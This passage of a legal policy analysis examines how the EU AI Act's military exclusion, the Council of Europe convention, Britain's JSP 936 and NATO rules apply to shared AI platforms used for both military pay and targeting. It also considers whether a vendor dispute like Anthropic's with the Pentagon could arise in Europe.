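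Rules that apply to systems are easier to audit, because a system has an owner, a budget and a security approval, and an auditor can check whether the right officials signed before the forces received it. This works well for a missile, whose purpose stays the same, but badly for a chatbot, which can change from an office tool to a planning tool in an afternoon without any new purchase or software. The directive's rule on modified weapons deals with part of this problem, but only for systems that officials have already classified as autonomous weapons.

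One could hold the entire system to the strictest duties that any of its uses requires. That would be safe for target nomination, but it would also subject a tool that fills in travel forms to weapons-style testing. Staff would look for ways around it, perhaps by moving office work to personal accounts or by not mentioning that they also use the tool for planning. Splitting the system into separate products would be more honest, and sometimes a good choice, but the department would lose the savings that led it to share a platform.

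A better arrangement would register systems and attach duties to their uses. Each platform would have a named owner and a short list of uses that need separate testing, including nominating targets, estimating civilian harm and forecasting stocks for current operations. It is hard to notice when a tool acquires one of these uses, but the platforms already produce some helpful signals. On the War Data Platform, a data steward must approve access to each category of records, so a request to connect an invoice assistant to ammunition data could automatically trigger a review. So could a request to send an assistant's output to the software that manages target lists.

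Access requests would not catch everything. An officer might type a few unclassified figures into GenAI.mil and ask how many aircraft an evacuation needs, without requesting any new data or connecting any software. For that kind of use, the department would have to rely on training, samples of the portal's records and the officer's willingness to report it.

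## European rules: the military exclusion and systems with two purposes

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. A system that also serves a civilian purpose comes under the Act, but an armed force may still use it for military work without following the Act's rules. The Act therefore does not cover using such a system to nominate targets, but it probably covers using it to pay soldiers and may classify that use as high-risk, although no provision or official guideline settles the point.

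### What the exclusion covers

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems "where and in so far" an organisation of any type sells or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that the exclusion depends on a system's purpose or use. It therefore covers an intelligence system that a private contractor runs for a ministry, but does not automatically cover a defence ministry's own systems.

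A recital is an introductory paragraph that explains a law and helps courts interpret it, but creates no duties of its own. *Recital 24* of the EU AI Act gives two reasons for the military exclusion. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and public international law is a more suitable framework for lethal force and other military activities. The recital also explains what happens when a system has two purposes or changes from one to the other.

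Suppose an army buys software to analyse drone video of a battlefield, then lends it to a civilian agency to look for flood victims. The system comes under the Act for the relief work, even if the loan lasts only a week. The agency must make sure the system complies, and the Commission adds that it must check this before the new use begins. This may take little effort, because the Act imposes strict duties on only some uses.

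If an army uses an ordinary commercial chatbot to summarise intelligence reports, that use is outside the EU AI Act, whether or not the army modifies the chatbot. The vendor still has to follow the Act's rules for the product it sells to civilians.

A vendor may also sell one system for both purposes from the start. The vendor must then make the system comply with the Act, but the army's military use remains exempt. The Commission gives the example of a company that offers both police and national security agencies a system for identifying people at a distance, for instance by their faces. The company and the police must meet the Act's requirements, but an intelligence agency using the same system to gather intelligence does not have to.

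In Europe, adding a civilian function to a military platform brings the platform under the Act. A vendor can avoid this by selling the military version as a separate product. In the United States, by contrast, a pay tool loses its civilian safeguards when an army moves it onto a command platform.

### The dispute over "exclusively"

Scholars disagree about how strictly to read the word "exclusively" in the Act's military exclusion. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) reads it strictly, so that the Act exempts only purely military systems and still applies to dual-use technologies. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) makes a similar argument about a different exemption, for AI that developers build for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. It concludes that "sole" excludes systems with several purposes from that exemption, and the same reasoning would apply to "exclusively".

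Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, sees a larger gap. He told Tech Policy Press, in *Europe's AI Act leaves a gap for military AI entering civilian life*, that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems and leaves military AI "largely outside regulation". He is right about dual-use systems as far as the articles go, since they never mention them, but the recital discusses them at some length.

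The phrase "where and in so far" also counts against the strictest reading, that one civilian use brings every use of a system under the Act. On that reading, an army that ran its payroll on its targeting platform would have to make its targeting comply too, which the recital rules out. The most consistent interpretation is that a vendor must comply if it sells the system for any civilian purpose, while an army must assess each use separately.

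ECNL (2022), a European legal organisation for civil society, complained that a draft left it unclear whether the exclusion covered peacekeeping and other activities without lethal force. The legislators cleared this up in the final recital, which covers military and defence activities in general, but neither the recital nor Article 2 defines a military purpose.

*The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the exclusion conflicts with earlier EU case law and that a future ruling could narrow it. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a national security purpose alone does not exempt a state's measure from EU law. That precedent would make it hard for a government to exempt its whole personnel system by labelling it "national security".

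### Who decides the purpose

The provider first decides a system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give national market surveillance authorities the task of supervising the provider's assessment, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The Commission presented the draft on 19 May 2026 and has no formal timetable for adopting it, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

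A vendor cannot avoid the strict rules by describing its product vaguely. If it presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. An "any lawful use" clause like the one the Pentagon requires would therefore be a problem for a vendor in Europe, because it would be evidence that the vendor had not excluded high-risk uses.

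A customer can also change an AI system's purpose. If a vendor clearly excludes pay decisions from a chatbot's intended uses and a ministry adapts it to make them anyway, the ministry may take on the vendor's duties. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* asks whether a single employee could make their employer take on these duties by using Microsoft's Copilot to screen job applications in breach of Microsoft's policy, perhaps without management knowing. The same question would arise if a clerk began using an office chatbot to decide allowances.

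In Europe, unlike in the American cases, acceptable-use policies help determine which legal duties apply and who has them, at least for civilian uses. But a policy does not protect a customer that ignores it. An employer that uses AI to infer its workers' emotions generally breaks one of the Act's bans, even if the vendor's terms forbid that use.

If the system ran on a classified network, a market surveillance authority would in practice rely on the ministry's description of what the system does. The ministry would then largely be judging its own claim to the exclusion, at least until an employee complained or a court asked for evidence.

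### Is paying soldiers a military purpose?

The stronger argument is that the military exclusion does not cover a system that calculates soldiers' housing allowances, because the ministry is acting as an employer. It calculates allowances for much the same reasons as a railway company or a hospital, and under the Commission's guidelines, what matters is a system's purpose, not who owns it. One could argue instead that everything an army does is for defence, including paying its staff, and that the exclusion therefore applies. The American Congress dealt with a similar question by excepting payroll from its definition of a national security system, but European legislators wrote no such exception.

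The closest precedent is *B.K. v Republika Slovenija* (2021), in which a former Slovenian non-commissioned officer sought overtime pay for guard duty. The Court of Justice held that EU working-time rules can apply to soldiers' ordinary service, including administrative work, but not to actual operations or certain kinds of training. The working-time rules have their own wording, so the ruling does not decide the question for AI, but it shows that the court will separate an army's ordinary work from its military operations.

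Running a pay tool on a secret server would not by itself take it outside the Act, because the Act does not classify systems by the network they run on. A ministry would have a better case for exclusion if the tool also used the pay records to estimate the strength of combat units, but the system would then have two purposes, and the Act would still cover the pay function.

### When payroll counts as high-risk

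The Act bans a few practices, places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, requires some others to be transparent, and leaves most AI alone. Annex III lists the high-risk uses in eight areas, one of which is employment. It covers systems for recruitment, and those meant to:

- make decisions affecting the terms of work, promotion or dismissal;
- allocate tasks on the basis of behaviour or personal traits; or
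- monitor and evaluate workers.

The Commission's draft counts "pay entitlements" among the terms of work. One of its examples is a ride-hailing platform that adjusts drivers' pay by their ratings. Another is a public administration that assigns civil servants to posts, so the draft covers public employers too. It has no example about payroll, but it treats refusing a leave request as a decision that affects the terms of work, and refusing a sergeant's housing allowance is very similar. A system meant to decide who receives an allowance is therefore probably high-risk.

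The European Commission reads the Act as classifying a system by its intended purpose, so a human signature does not change its classification. A decision counts even if a person formally takes it but relies significantly on the system's output. Under the American rules for civilian systems, by contrast, the same software could fall into different categories depending on how careful the clerk using it is.

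Much payroll software will nevertheless fall outside these rules. A program that only applies fixed formulas written by people may not count as AI under the Act. An exemption also covers systems that pose little risk because they perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare material for a person to assess. The draft exempts a tool that compiles attendance records and one that reminds a manager when a contract is about to end. A tool that detects that an allowance stopped in March, and leaves the clerk to find the rule and decide, is much like these. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals.

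High-risk systems must work accurately and as intended, and people must be able to oversee them. Their providers must also manage risks and control data quality. These duties would be useful for a pay office because they require somebody to check the system's answers as well as the network's security.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. The main dates now are:

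| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans concerning non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including employment (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |
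| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

If a defence ministry starts using a high-risk pay assistant in January 2027, it has until August 2030 to make the assistant comply with the rules, unless the design changes significantly after 2 December 2027. Replacing the underlying model might count as such a change. If the ministry first uses the assistant in January 2028, the assistant must comply from the start.

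### What the duties for general-purpose models add

The exclusion in Article 2 covers AI "systems" and does not mention "models". In the Act, a model is the component that developers train, and a system is the product built around it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* points out that the exemption for scientific research covers both, so the omission from Article 2 may be deliberate. If Article 2 is taken literally, the Act's duties for general-purpose models would apply even to a model sold only to armies. A government could object that Article 2 also protects the member states' powers over national security.

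The objection hardly matters for a shared model, because a developer that also sells the model to European civilians has these duties anyway. The developer must document how it made the model and share information about it with the companies that build on it. If the model is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk", the developer must also assess and reduce that risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that makes it easier to develop biological weapons.

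An army that buys the same weights also benefits from this work. If the developer repairs a fault for its civilian customers, the army gets the repair once it installs the new version. But the duties do not require anyone to test whether the model confuses farm lorries with rocket launchers. They can also raise costs or limit what is on sale. The Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) warns armed forces that exemptions are "at best" porous for dual-use technology, because civilian rules shape the tools they can buy.

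Who supervises an AI product depends on who built it. If one company supplies both the model and the chatbot, the Commission's AI Office normally supervises that company, while a national authority supervises a ministry that uses the chatbot for civilian work. If a contractor builds a pay assistant on another company's model, the national authority normally supervises the contractor as well as the ministry, and the AI Office supervises only the model's developer.

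### The sample tasks under the Act

The munitions forecast has two rows in the table because a budget office and a headquarters would use it for different purposes.

| Task | Does the exclusion apply? | Duties for the system |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a soldier's pay | Probably not, because the purpose is employment | High-risk duties if the system is meant to decide entitlements; few if it only flags errors |
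| Forecasting five years of munitions purchases | Probably, because the purpose is defence | Few even if the Act applied, because Annex III has no category for it |
| Forecasting Thursday's stocks at a headquarters | Yes | None |
| Nominating a target for a commander to approve | Yes | None |

If a vendor sold one platform for all of these tasks, the pay function would bring the platform under the Act, but the high-risk duties would not necessarily extend to its other functions. The Commission's draft treats several AI components as one system if their joint output influences a decision about an individual, but leaves out functions that are "genuinely separable". A pay screen and a target list are separable. A tool that scores soldiers in combat exercises would be harder to separate from a program that used those scores to rank the soldiers for promotion.

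The strictest duties therefore apply to the task whose mistakes are easiest to reverse. This is defensible, since a law on the internal market is poorly suited to regulating air strikes and international law already restricts them. But international law sets no accuracy test for software that proposes targets, and national rules are hard to examine. Governments often do not publish them, so a researcher cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence instruments partly for this reason.

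### The Council of Europe, Britain and NATO

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty commits governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence", without the AI Act's qualifier "exclusively". A military payroll tool could therefore fall outside the convention more easily than outside the AI Act, because almost anything an army does relates to defence. The exemption for national security activities is narrower, because states that use it are still expected to respect international law and democratic institutions.

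Britain's Ministry of Defence has put office and combat AI under one set of rules, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024. It requires teams across the ministry to assess safety and ethical risks in proportion to what the system does. A pay assistant and a targeting tool can therefore receive different levels of scrutiny without anyone first deciding whether payroll is military. This suits mixed deployment better than a military exclusion does. The weakness is that JSP 936 is internal policy, so the ministry largely supervises itself and can change the rules without a vote in Parliament.

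NATO bought its own version of Maven from Palantir in March 2025, about six months after setting out what it needed. The software is for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's military operations. The AI Act does not cover that purpose. If the NATO version took on clerical work, as the American one has, its purpose might no longer be exclusively military and the Act might apply. NATO's legal immunities could still make the Act hard to enforce against the alliance.

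### Could Anthropic's dispute happen in Europe?

In *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, Constantin (2026) argues that the dispute could not take the same form in Europe, where a laboratory that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract and would have "no designation to challenge and no regulator to appeal to".

The first part of the argument is correct. The AI Act gives a vendor no right to limit military uses. Both of Anthropic's limits, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, concern activities that a government could often place under the exclusion. A market surveillance authority would be little help either, because it enforces the Act against vendors and users and does not settle disputes about contract terms.

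However, Anthropic challenged the designations in the United States under procurement law and the constitutional protection of speech, not AI regulation, and European law has counterparts to both grounds. The EU's 2009 directive on defence procurement lets an authority exclude a supplier, even on secret evidence, if it considers the supplier too unreliable to rule out a risk to national security. The directive also lets suppliers seek review. A state can sometimes avoid these procedures by invoking its essential security interests, but it may then have to justify that in court.

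European governments have also excluded technology companies on security grounds. Sweden's telecoms regulator barred Huawei's equipment from the country's new 5G networks in 2020, and Huawei challenged the decision in the Swedish courts and lost. That case concerned a Chinese manufacturer and fears of espionage, so it is a weak guide to how a court would treat a domestic company that had openly refused a contract term. But it is a counterexample to the claim that a European vendor would have nothing to challenge.

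A European dispute would therefore have a different legal basis but could follow much the same course, in which a ministry demands unrestricted use, the vendor refuses, the ministry excludes the vendor as unreliable, and the vendor goes to court. The exclusion could also cover payroll, depending on how broadly the ministry defined it. The AI Act would not stop the ministry from removing the vendor's model from every office.

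European ministries that buy American models also risk losing them to a US government order. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access to them overnight, as Constantin notes. A similar order could cut off a European pay office and headquarters on the same day, even if neither had a dispute with the vendor.
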